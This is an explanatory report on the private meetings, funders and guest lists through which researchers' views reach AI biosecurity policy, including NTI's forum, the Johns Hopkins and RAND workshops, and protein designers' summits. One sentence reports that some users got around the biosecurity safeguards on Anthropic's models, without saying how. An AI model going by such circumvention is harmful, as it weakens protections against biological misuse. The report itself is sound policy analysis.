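# Think-tank and NGO meetings that carry researchers' views into AI biosecurity policy

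## What these meetings are and who runs them

Since 2023, a small group of private organisations, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, has held closed meetings on how artificial intelligence could raise or lower biological risk. People in the field call the subject AIxBio, a term for the intersection of AI and the life sciences that covers benefits, such as faster vaccine development, as well as dangers. The organisation that calls a meeting, known as the convener, chooses the questions and invites staff of AI companies, life scientists, biosecurity specialists and government officials. They talk for a day or two and agree not to attribute remarks to speakers. The convener usually writes and publishes a report weeks or months later.

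The conveners write for governments, which also send people to listen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) held a meeting in November 2023 with around 50 participants, including staff of six leading AI companies and officials from the White House and several agencies.

### The models in question

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The worry is that a chatbot that explains, plans and troubleshoots could let many more people with little training, a few of them malicious, do some biological work. At a congressional event in 2023, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, made this case but added that language models had little ability to produce new insights and tended to invent false information, according to NTI.

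Biological design tools are specialised AI models that predict or design biological molecules, such as proteins. They matter most when used by experts, because they may expand what experts can make. In *AIxBio*, an overview of its work, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says governments should, at a minimum, address two harms: AI that makes it far easier to bring back dangerous viruses now extinct or confined to laboratories, and AI that helps create new pathogens able to start a pandemic in people, animals or plants.

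The size of either risk is disputed, including among people who attend these meetings. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that somebody still has to synthesise and test a computer-proposed design, and that the design may not work. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California. Participants thought that a usable biological weapon would probably remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups even with new technology, and that larger terrorist organisations mostly do not want one. They broadly saw emerging technologies as a net gain for US biodefence.

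### Why officials look outside government

Much of the knowledge an official needs to judge between these views is held outside government. Companies know what their frontier models can do and how customers use them. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that some users had got around the biosecurity safeguards on its models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. An outsider would probably not have discovered this. No federal law gives US regulators broad authority over AI, so federal officials depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them.

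Many design tools come from university laboratories, as the protein-structure program RoseTTAFold did at the University of Washington, though the best-known one, AlphaFold, came from Google DeepMind. Intelligence agencies and the specialists around them hold the knowledge of who might want a biological weapon. The Livermore participants remarked that little of this knowledge is public, because weapons programmes are secret and outsiders find it hard to tell work on a weapon from work on a vaccine against it. Some of it is already inside government, but officials cannot simply hand classified material to the people who test a company's models.

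Few people are experts in both AI and engineering biology (the redesign of living systems for a purpose), so the organisers of a UK symposium of more than 80 people on the two fields chose guests who could speak with authority on at least some of the questions (Edinburgh Innovations, 2026).

Speed is another reason for these meetings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that a participant at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 pointed out that the research then shaping AIxBio policy dated from 2024 and had tested models created in 2022. An official can learn more in an afternoon from someone who tests current models than from research on models three years old, but then has only that person's word for it. The US government has also cut back its own capacity to bring people together. Buchanan and colleagues report that it has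 stood down several national biosecurity institutions, including the White House coordinating function, and that hardly anyone works on connecting government and industry.

### Committees, conferences and hearings

Governments also have formal ways of getting advice on these questions. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology through the 2022 defence budget and told it to review what biotechnology means for national security and make recommendations, according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025). Private organisers set their own tasks, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on openness and balance, which apply to groups advising US agencies, do not normally govern whom they invite.

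The National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, come closer to the official model. The National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) lists the speakers, planning committee and funder of a two-day workshop in August 2026. The National Academies also publish biographies of their study members. According to one of these, Beth Cameron was an architect of NTI's biological programme and sits on NTI's AIxBio forum. But after releasing a report on AI and the life sciences in March 2025, the National Academies (2025) briefed members of Congress and their staff in closed sessions.

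Researchers usually present at a scientific conference by submitting a paper. For *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*, a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, they submitted work by an August deadline and learned in September whether the organisers had accepted it. Witnesses at congressional hearings speak under their own names and their testimony goes on the record. The Johns Hopkins center testified in this way on 17 December 2025 at a hearing on AI and biology. Think tanks also hold open events. The Atlantic Council published the panellists' names for *Pandora's prompt*, a day of discussion on AI and the biological threat that included a RAND researcher. The same institution may therefore take part in public events and also hold private meetings.

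### The conveners

NTI began with a focus on nuclear weapons and now has a biological arm, NTI | bio, which runs the most regular series of meetings. Its annual gathering, the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, met in Cambridge in 2024, according to NTI, and in Amsterdam the next year (NTI, 2025). It also runs a standing international group of more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US attended the group's first meeting, held online in April 2024, according to NTI. Technical working groups, including one on biological design tools, prepare material for the full group to discuss, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. NTI also lists the adoption of national and global governance among the forum's objectives, so it hosts the discussion with a policy aim of its own.

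The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research center on epidemics and biosecurity. In November 2023, a month after the White House issued an executive order on AI, it held a meeting where participants discussed what legal requirements might be warranted for highly capable models. From then until June 2026, its published AIxBio work consisted mainly of comments to federal agencies, journal articles and testimony, and it lists no second meeting report.

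RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, treats its workshops as small research projects. It held one with NTI in Paris, alongside the AI Action Summit of February 2025. RAND staff sent out questionnaires beforehand and then ran three sessions, on risk thresholds, research agendas and collaboration. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. At a second workshop, in January 2026, 22 people worked in small teams, each of which had to design ways to reduce the risk from AI-enabled biological threats and explain how those measures might fail. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

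RAND's partner in that second workshop was Helena, an organisation that picks global problems and sets up a project for each. Helena had entered the field early, and its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* describes how it consulted nearly 100 experts from January 2023, then brought senior leaders together for two and a half days at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy.

Scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. Its AIxBio roundtable was part of an 18-month series on AI and global risk that also covered nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and military uses, and ended in May 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). FAS's partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology and also funded the roundtable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank,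 works on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology, and advises the UK government directly.

Of the groups that run these meetings, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) is the closest to laboratory research. In *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a submission to a US standards agency, it describes itself as a nonprofit public-private partnership whose members are researchers in the field, with a working group on security. It took up AI early, in a white paper by Johnson, Sinclair and Mackelprang (2023), *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026, according to IndiaBioscience, EBRC and the Indian Institute of Science held a workshop in Bengaluru on synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on orders and customers.

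Protein designers had a meeting closer to their own work in January 2025. These scientists build or use computational tools to create new proteins. Rivera, Hanke and colleagues published the meeting's recommended actions in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*.

### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

The Livermore and National Academies workshops appear below for comparison with the private ones.

| Date | Host | Place | Declared participants | Published output |
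|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Helena | Bellagio, Italy | – | Chairperson's statement with named endorsers |
| 29 November 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | – | around 50 | Summary of the center's own views, December 2023 |
| 10–11 April 2024 | NTI | Online | more than 25 | News summary |
| June 2024 | NTI | Cambridge, UK | more than 25 | News summary |
| January 2025 | Responsible Biodesign Workshop (Rivera and colleagues) | – | – | Recommended actions |
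| 11 February 2025 | RAND and NTI (Attal-Juncqua and colleagues) | Paris | about 25 | Report, September 2025 |
| 12 June 2025 | Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | Washington | over 50 | Report with three background papers, January 2026 |
| 2025 | NTI | Amsterdam | – | News summary |
| 14–15 January 2026 | RAND and Helena (Attal-Juncqua and colleagues) | Washington | 22 | Proceedings, May 2026 |
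| 24–25 February 2026 | EBRC and Indian Institute of Science (IndiaBioscience) | Bengaluru | – | Press account |
| 18–19 March 2026 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Buchanan and colleagues) | Livermore, California | – | Summary without speakers' names |
| 20 May 2026 | Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | Washington | – | Report on AI and global security, presented the same evening |
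| 11–12 August 2026 | National Academy of Medicine | In person and online | – | Public agenda; discussions feed a later study |

Private hosts that gave a head count reported between 22 and a little over 50 attendees. Publication times varied more, from under three weeks for the Johns Hopkins center's summary to about seven months each for the reports on the Paris workshop and the Washington roundtable. Seven months is a long time for advice on frontier models, and guests at the roundtable had complained that evidence lagged behind the technology.

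Most of these texts are summaries in which the host states its own conclusions without committing participants to them. The Johns Hopkins center said that its recommendations were its views alone and that the meeting had not sought consensus. Statements signed by named people are rarer. Helena's is one, and NTI's forum produced another in 2025, backed by more than 35 experts.

### The Chatham House Rule and not-for-attribution

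Several of these hosts promise confidentiality under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute of international affairs that adopted it in 1927. Participants "are free to use the information received", but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant. They may repeat the arguments to anyone, so the discussion itself is not secret. Any group may use the Rule, for all or part of a meeting. Chatham House holds most of its own events on the record and goes "off the record" when it considers the Rule not strict enough.

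The Chatham House Rule also protects the identities of other participants, which is easy to overlook. In *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for its own events, the Washington think tank Resources for the Future explains that who attended is confidential but what they said is not. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told people attending one of its symposia that it would not circulate a list of attendees.

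Not-for-attribution meetings are less strict than those held under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may report remarks without naming the speaker, but the host may also publish the names of everyone present, which the Rule as written forbids. The Johns Hopkins center chose the not-for-attribution format in 2023 and published its report, *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), with the agenda and an attendee list. Outsiders can therefore see which companies and agencies attended, but not which of them argued for what.

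In practice, meetings do not always fit these definitions neatly. At Bellagio, many participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule because of their government posts, while other experts put their names to the final statement. The Federation of American Scientists announced that discussion at its May 2026 forum on Capitol Hill would be under the Rule, but the same page named "summit participants", including two members of the House of Representatives and reporters from Axios and Bloomberg (*AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum*, 2026). Because the names were already public, the Rule could conceal little more than who said what.

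## Who pays for the meetings and who sets the questions

In September 2024, nine months before its roundtable on AI and biology, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) accepted $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute. The money was to fund the whole series that the roundtable belonged to, including fellowships, research and a closing summit in Washington, according to FAS's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). So the host and funder had settled the general subject, AI and global risk, well before the roundtable met.

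The Future of Life Institute, which funded the roundtable, has a public position on how dangerous AI is. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on advanced AI development, and it has also worked on the EU's AI Act. Its page about another grant, *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025), lists current projects that include work on a global AI agreement and a "Statement on Superintelligence". When FAS announced its grant from the institute, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, wrote that the power of AI systems "continues to grow unchecked".

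### The roundtable of 12 June 2025

The 50-odd guests at the Lyle Hotel in Washington came from universities, companies and government. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, along with officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Both politicians are Democrats, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress at the time. FAS gives the two offices as examples and published no full guest list, so Republican staff may have come too.

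Participants received three papers in advance. FAS staff wrote the second and third. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, wrote the first, on how to think about the risks. It covered the history of biological weapons and what AI might change, and was probably the common starting point for guests who knew only one of the two fields.

Chaudhry included evidence against alarm. In a RAND exercise, experts found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, also not statistically significant. He treated these results as baselines that later models might exceed, and noted that OpenAI had since rated a newer model, o3, as a medium risk. He also mentioned a proposal to license the riskiest biological AI tools,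 much as governments control nuclear technology, but only if dangerous capabilities clearly emerged. He concluded that the US must work towards "a regime of oversight and regulation over high-risk AI systems". He stated the evidence fairly, but his recommendation was close to what his employer campaigns for.

The FAS papers gave more space to doubt, so participants heard sceptical views from the host's own staff. In a paper on ways to reduce the risk, Oliver Stephenson quoted a 2024 study that called research on AI and biological risk "nascent" and "often speculative". He also mentioned the shortage of people who know both fields, which may be one reason a host would turn to its funder for an author. Yong-Bee Lim wrote that some experts consider biological weapons inevitable while others see high barriers to making them. He warned that hype about new technologies tends to bring cycles of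 feast and famine.

Chaudhry and Stephenson both promised to supply discussion questions. The published versions of their papers don't include the questions, so outsiders know what the participants read but not exactly what the organisers asked them.

After the meeting FAS drew up five policy options, which it presented as its own and not the participants'. They were a rapid federal programme to test how much AI helps with biological tasks, a longer research agenda on the same question, stronger synthesis screening, controlled access to risky AI capabilities, and better coordination among federal agencies. Chaudhry had written about testing and about overlapping agencies, but participants raised both subjects too, and Stephenson had covered screening and safeguards, so the overlap is weak evidence that the funder shaped the result. The options do not include a licensing regime or a pause,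 either of which the institute may have hoped for.

FAS was fairly open about the arrangement. Its report acknowledges the Future of Life Institute's funding, gives the employer of each paper's author, and adds that the views are those of the report's authors and not necessarily of funders or participants. The report omits the sum, $1.5 million, but FAS had already announced it, and the institute's grant page, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, gives the same figure. FAS does not say whether the institute helped to choose the guests or read a draft. By comparison, only 35% of the North American think tanks that answered a survey disclose their funding sources, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025).

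The project closed in May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where the Federation of American Scientists gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for their leadership on AI policy. It praised Blackburn for removing from a federal bill a provision that would have stopped states for ten years from protecting their citizens against AI harms. Another award went to the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president, said the window for "sensible guardrails" was closing quickly. By this point the project was doing advocacy as well as research, and its funder and host were both speaking to an audience that included legislators.

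### The foundations behind several hosts

The Future of Life Institute's grant is small compared with what other hosts have received from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy has funded at least four of these groups: the Johns Hopkins center, NTI, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the center's grant that year was the largest Open Philanthropy had made in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the London think tank's grant under both biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI.

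Two of the Johns Hopkins figures below are less certain than the rest because they come from Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant data from other sources. One of them, from Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, concerns Sentinel Bio, a newer philanthropic fund that also advises other donors. The information about the OpenAI grant comes from Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to*.

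| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Award date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Open Philanthropy | $16 million over three years | January 2017 | Includes general operating support |
| NTI | Open Philanthropy | $6 million over three years | October 2017 | Biosecurity programme |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki | $10 million over three years | March 2023 | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemic risks |
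| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million to match other donations | August 2024 | General support |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $14 million | – | At its president's discretion; he assigned it to biosecurity |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | A donor advised by Sentinel Bio, according to Longterm Wiki | $1,076,000 | – | General support |
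| FAS | Future of Life Institute | $1.5 million | September 2024 (announced) | AI and global risk, over 18 months |
| NTI | OpenAI, according to Scientific American | Not disclosed | – | Sharing information on AI and biological risk |

The five Open Philanthropy grants in the table total about $51 million, before any matching money. That excludes other awards, such as a July 2018 grant to NTI and a September 2019 grant to the Johns Hopkins center.

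These sums are not budgets for meetings. The two 2017 grants helped pay for biosecurity teams that later had the staff and contacts to hold AIxBio meetings. Each grant covered three years, so both should have run out before the first of those meetings in 2023. The Johns Hopkins grant of March 2023, if the date is right, was still running when the center met AI companies and officials that November.

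General support also leaves the recipient free to choose its own projects. Open Philanthropy went further and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide where the money should go. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, paid FAS to examine a subject they had agreed on. A foundation that gives general support has less say over a particular meeting, but it has already decided which organisations can afford to hold one.

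People also move between funders and hosts. Jaime Yassif, who spoke about AI and biological risk for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) at the 2023 congressional event, had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy, where she was the investigator for a $6 million grant to NTI in 2017. NTI later announced her hiring and a further Open Philanthropy grant in the same notice. Expertise in this field is scarce, and such a move is not improper in itself. But it suggests that funder and host already saw the problem in much the same way. If so, the funder would have little need to give instructions.

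Sentinel Bio funds other organisations and also works with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It was among the founding signatories of an agreement to build biosecurity into research funding, which NTI launched in 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a funder of vaccine development, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*. Sentinel Bio also helped fund a biosecurity fellowship at Rosetta Commons, a community of scientists who develop protein-modelling software. The fellow, Samuel Curtis, co-hosted the protein designers' Responsible Biodesign Workshop in January 2025, which about 40 people attended in person. In the months before, he had used surveys and discussion groups to ask scientists how they would define a risky tool. Sentinel Bio therefore helped pay for the preparation, but many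 of the questions had first been put to the scientists whose work was under discussion.

OpenAI's grant to NTI is the closest any host comes to taking money from the industry under discussion. The company chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants and set aside $1 million to share among them, plus up to $1 million each in credits for using its models. NTI's project looks at what stops developers and biosecurity experts from sharing information about risks across borders and between laboratories. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American that the aim was for people at such discussions to know "the boundaries in which they can have those discussions". The cash is modest, but OpenAI has a direct interest in what the project concludes about how far AI companies and outside experts can talk to each other.

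### Evidence from nuclear policy

Research on nuclear weapons policy, NTI's original field, offers some evidence on how donors affect think tanks. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris summarise their study of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Donors who want to abolish the weapons gave very little by comparison. The researchers also interviewed think-tank analysts and donors' grant managers.

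The study described in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) found outright censorship to be rare. One analyst told the researchers about a project that ended after a major funder intervened. Another said his whole institute went bankrupt when a government under the US nuclear umbrella withdrew its support, a decision he considered political.

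Self-censorship was much more common. Egeland and Pelopidas write that most of the analysts they interviewed admitted to it, and Responsible Statecraft puts the share at nearly all. Analysts softened their arguments or avoided certain topics for fear of losing current or future donors, and several worried that bold proposals for disarmament would scare funders away. One grant manager for a weapons company said they were "not that interested in the research" and gave the money to improve the company's image. Sinclair reports in *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo* that a former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state called paying potential critics a good way to avoid a debate.

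Egeland and Pelopidas attach most weight to a third effect, which occurs before any writing begins. Funders decide which institutes and research agendas to support, and so which groups of analysts prosper. One interviewee told them, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse."

Because all 45 institutions in the study took such money, the researchers had no comparison group without it. Most think tanks do not disclose the size of their donations, so the researchers could not test whether larger gifts do more to narrow the debate. Interviewees may also have said that colleagues and donors held them back when their own judgement did. The journal article ends by advising readers to treat think tanks with large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. The two researchers are milder in their later summary, where they say they value and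 rely on the work of many of these institutions and worry mainly about the effect on the field as a whole. The interviews support the milder conclusion better.

### How much of this applies to biosecurity

The funders have different motives. A weapons company has a product to protect. A foundation such as Open Philanthropy sells nothing and gives money to make pandemics less likely, so an analyst who criticises biological weapons will not offend it. OpenAI is more like the weapons companies because rules on AI would affect its business, but it has given the hosts far less than the foundations have.

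The third effect can arise without a bad motive. A foundation that believes engineered pandemics could be catastrophic will tend to support people who agree, and a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to apply. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Johns Hopkins center include the phrase "global catastrophic risks" in their titles. This selection may affect what the field as a whole tells officials even if every report is honest. The Livermore workshop, held by a government laboratory, produced a notably more sceptical summary than most of the private meetings. That is only weak evidence of an effect, because it is one case with different guests, and participants at the FAS roundtable also warned against confident claims.

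The pressure to please a donor probably carries over from nuclear policy too. Three-year grants have to be renewed, and a grant manager in the nuclear study remarked that recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal". In biosecurity the same funder supports several of the main hosts, so a researcher who offends it cannot easily get away from it by changing employer. The funder could also leave. According to the Wilson Center, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations withdrew from nuclear policy because they saw too little measurable progress towards their policy goals. A similar decision by Coefficient Giving could weaken four organisations at once, and the risk of one could tempt hosts to show their funder quick results in legislation.

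The hosts reply that funders do not dictate findings. In *Who We Are*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes its research as independent and thanks supporters including Coefficient Giving, the World Health Organization, and the Gates and Rockefeller foundations. FAS has its disclaimer, and its policy options support the claim because they leave out the Future of Life Institute's best-known demand. Egeland and Pelopidas would accept much of this, since they found that funders often have little say over what a particular analyst writes. But funders can choose the subject without dictating the findings, and FAS's subject came with the grant.

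### NTI's plan for an independent forum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has addressed that problem more directly than the others. Its 2024 white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, proposed that NTI's international forum become an independent body with its own staff within two to three years. Philanthropies or governments could fund the forum, and whoever ran it was to protect it from the "undue influence of any one organization or government". NTI also wanted the forum to be open about its finances.

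NTI compared seven organisations as possible models for the forum, including the World Economic Forum and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. It considered three long-term options: making the forum a UN agency or similar standard-setting body, making it an independent organisation, or placing it inside the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies. A UN agency would have the most authority, but ICAO takes about two years to agree a standard, and NTI thought governments were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI. It therefore judged an independent organisation more feasible, at least for the foreseeable future.

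Under the plan, the forum's members and outside experts would help choose subjects for fixed-term working groups. NTI did not promise to publish how members chose the subjects, though doing so would let outsiders see whose concerns had prevailed. It also wanted companies to help govern the forum, following the World Economic Forum's example. This might win the trust of AI developers, but it would also give them a say in what the forum examines, even if the forum did not depend on a single donor.

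NTI was still running the forum in 2025, when the forum produced its signed statement. The period NTI set itself, counted from 2024, ends in 2026 or 2027. The forum will also need a steady income to be independent. On Think Tanks reports that US government funding for think tanks is shrinking. Philanthropies are therefore the likelier source, but few of them have put large sums into this field.

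## Who is invited, and where protein designers come in

A meeting's subject partly determines who is invited. The clearest public example is the meeting of 29 November 2023, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the agenda and a full list of attendees. Most private hosts describe their guests only in general terms.

### The Johns Hopkins guest list

The meeting ran from ten in the morning to three in the afternoon at the Hotel Washington, close to the White House. The center asked its guests to consider two questions:

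- What new legal and regulatory requirements are needed to reduce severe AIxBio risks from foundation models, beyond those in the White House's recent executive order on AI?
- What is the best way to hold the developers and deployers of these models accountable for protecting the public?

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including the frontier models behind chatbots.

The center asked what new requirements "are needed", which assumed that some were. Later in the day it left the matter more open, asking what requirements, "if any", should go beyond testing and audits, and whether the law needed new forms of liability for models that followed the rules and still caused harm. A guest who thought the executive order was enough could therefore have said so, but only after a morning session about which models should face mandatory tests.

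The center named 51 participants. The table sorts them by the affiliation printed beside each name.

| Group | Number | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 19 | White House (10), Energy (3), Defense (2), State (2), Commerce (1), Homeland Security (1) |
| AI companies | 9 | Amazon (2), Meta (2), Microsoft (2), Anthropic (1), Google DeepMind (1), OpenAI (1) |
| The host | 7 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
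| UK government | 4 | Cabinet Office, taking part remotely |
| RAND | 4 | RAND |
| Universities | 4 | Johns Hopkins, MIT, Stanford, Yale Law School |
| Others | 4 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Gryphon Scientific, Pathway Policy Group, Watson-Kelly |

Officials made up almost half of the attendees. Six of the ten from the White House worked for the National Security Council, two for the pandemic preparedness office and two for the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nobody came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research and the agency that most university biologists deal with. The department may have declined an invitation, which an attendee list would not show.

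The AI companies sent nine people to the meeting on new legal requirements. The center did not print their job titles, so outsiders cannot tell how many tested models and how many handled government relations.

The list includes no protein design laboratory. Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, sent one person, who may have worked on either biology or chatbots. One of the four university guests came from a law school, and the center gave no departments for the other three. The list also includes no companies that make synthetic DNA, although these companies run the checks that would catch many dangerous designs.

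The lack of protein designers fits the questions discussed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that the discussions had not covered the misuse of biological design tools "in great detail", beyond noting that those risks also deserved attention soon. A host that wants to talk about chatbots has no obvious reason to invite protein designers, and five hours is a short time even for one subject.

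But the executive order that the center started from also covered biological models. According to Rosetta Commons, it set reporting requirements for developers who used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model mainly on biological sequence data. Protein designers later made clear that they had strong views on that rule, but no design laboratory was represented when the guests discussed what should follow the order.

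At least two participants later wrote about such tools. Doni Bloomfield, one of the hosts, and Jassi Pannu, who attended from Stanford, were lead authors of articles on AI and biosecurity in *Science* and *Nature* in 2024. Protein designers cited both articles in a letter to the US government that December, *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). The letter cites Bloomfield's article for several proposed controls on the designers' tools, including limits on access to trained models. The November meeting may not have led to either article, but people already in contact with officials in 2023 helped frame the next year's debate on design tools.

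### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI designed its forum for a longer conversation among a wider range of countries. Members are meant to agree on what the risks are, help develop tools and practices that protect useful research, and encourage governments to adopt rules. NTI says the forum brings together policymakers, AI developers, specialists in biosecurity and AI safety, and life scientists.

It names 19 of the "more than 25" members, those who "wished to highlight their participation", so at least seven are unnamed. The table groups the 19 by where their organisations are based.

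| Region | Named members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 7 | Advanced Research + Invention Agency, Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, Google DeepMind, International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science, RAND, Sentinel Bio, Twist Bioscience |
| Asia and the Middle East | 6 | Applied Science University (Jordan), Concordia AI, Indian Institute of Science, National University of Singapore, Tianjin University, United Services Institution of India |
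| Africa | 3 | African Center of Excellence for Genomics of Infectious Diseases, Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Tech Governance Project |
| Latin America | 1 | ArgIQ |
| No affiliation given | 2 | – |

Ten of the forum's 17 members with an affiliation come from outside Europe and North America, while nobody at the Johns Hopkins meeting did. The forum's reach matters because DNA suppliers and AI developers work in many countries, and a rule that only the US and UK accept would leave gaps.

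Employers are a rough guide to expertise. Five of the named members work on health security or infectious disease, and three work for AI developers or groups concerned with AI policy. Two deal with DNA synthesis: James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, and Piers Millett, whose organisation provides a screening tool. Two work in defence and security research, and two work for bodies that fund science. The other three with an affiliation could fit several of these groups.

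None of the 19 people on the public list works for a government ministry. The closest is Nicole Wheeler, who works for the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a research funder set up by the British state. But NTI says that policymakers belong to the forum, so officials probably preferred to stay off the list. If so, the list understates their share. People from companies may also have stayed off, since Anthropic attended the first meeting but is not listed.

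Nobody on the list is affiliated with a protein design laboratory, but one member, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, appears to be the lead author of the company's account of how it assessed AlphaFold 3 for biological risk before releasing it. According to Curtis and colleagues, that assessment included interviews with outside experts in DNA synthesis, virology and national security. The forum can therefore draw on direct experience of a leading design tool, though from a company and not from the university groups that produce many other such tools.

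### The forum's working groups

Much of the forum's technical discussion takes place in two working groups, one on safeguards for biological design tools and the other on risk assessment, tests of AI models and "horizon scanning", the search for technical advances that might change the risk. According to NTI, more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations attended the groups' first online sessions, on 25 September and 17 October 2024. That is about twice the number of forum members, so the working groups let NTI consult more people. NTI did not name the attendees, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them build design tools.

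The groups started with an existing agenda. Earlier that year, NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) had set out questions for the field and offered them as a guide for the forum. The agenda followed a recommendation in an earlier NTI report. Experts could disagree with the outline once they joined, but NTI had already decided which problems to present to them.

One discussant praised the second group for having "a lot of expertise in areas that are adjacent to AI", such as synthesis screening and laboratory automation. The discussant argued that AI might become much riskier as these fields advance, which is a good reason to look beyond AI companies for guests.

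The design-tool group discussed recording metadata about how someone produced a design. The group thought DNA suppliers could use it to judge what a customer intended. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (November 2024) included the same idea, with cryptographic signatures to make the records harder to fake.

A few weeks later Curtis and colleagues argued that nobody can reliably tell a user's intentions from the inputs to a design tool. Requests to a chatbot are in ordinary language and may contain clues, but a design tool receives protein sequences or the positions of atoms, which look much the same whether the user wants a medicine or a weapon. Metadata might still help, because it could record more than the sequence. Tool builders are best placed to say how much more it would reveal and how much work it would be for a small laboratory to collect.

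The two groups were closer on managed access, which lets approved users work with a tool while keeping others out. The same NTI paper proposed a shared platform for it. Protein designers worried that small academic groups lack the staff and equipment to run such controls, and that a strict rule could make some tools unavailable to anyone. They asked for outside support if controls proved necessary. A shared platform might provide that support if it still let other researchers modify the tools, which was another of their conditions.

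### The Seattle summit

Protein designers had started organising their own discussions before either of these groups met. On 25 October 2023, five weeks before the Johns Hopkins meeting, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held a summit in Seattle. The institute's director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design.

Academics from several countries attended the Institute for Protein Design's summit, along with people from industry, philanthropy and government, and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* names the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and its later *Responsible AI in Protein Science* adds ethicists and science publishers to the list. Including publishers made sense because journals decide whether scientists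 must release a model's code along with their results.

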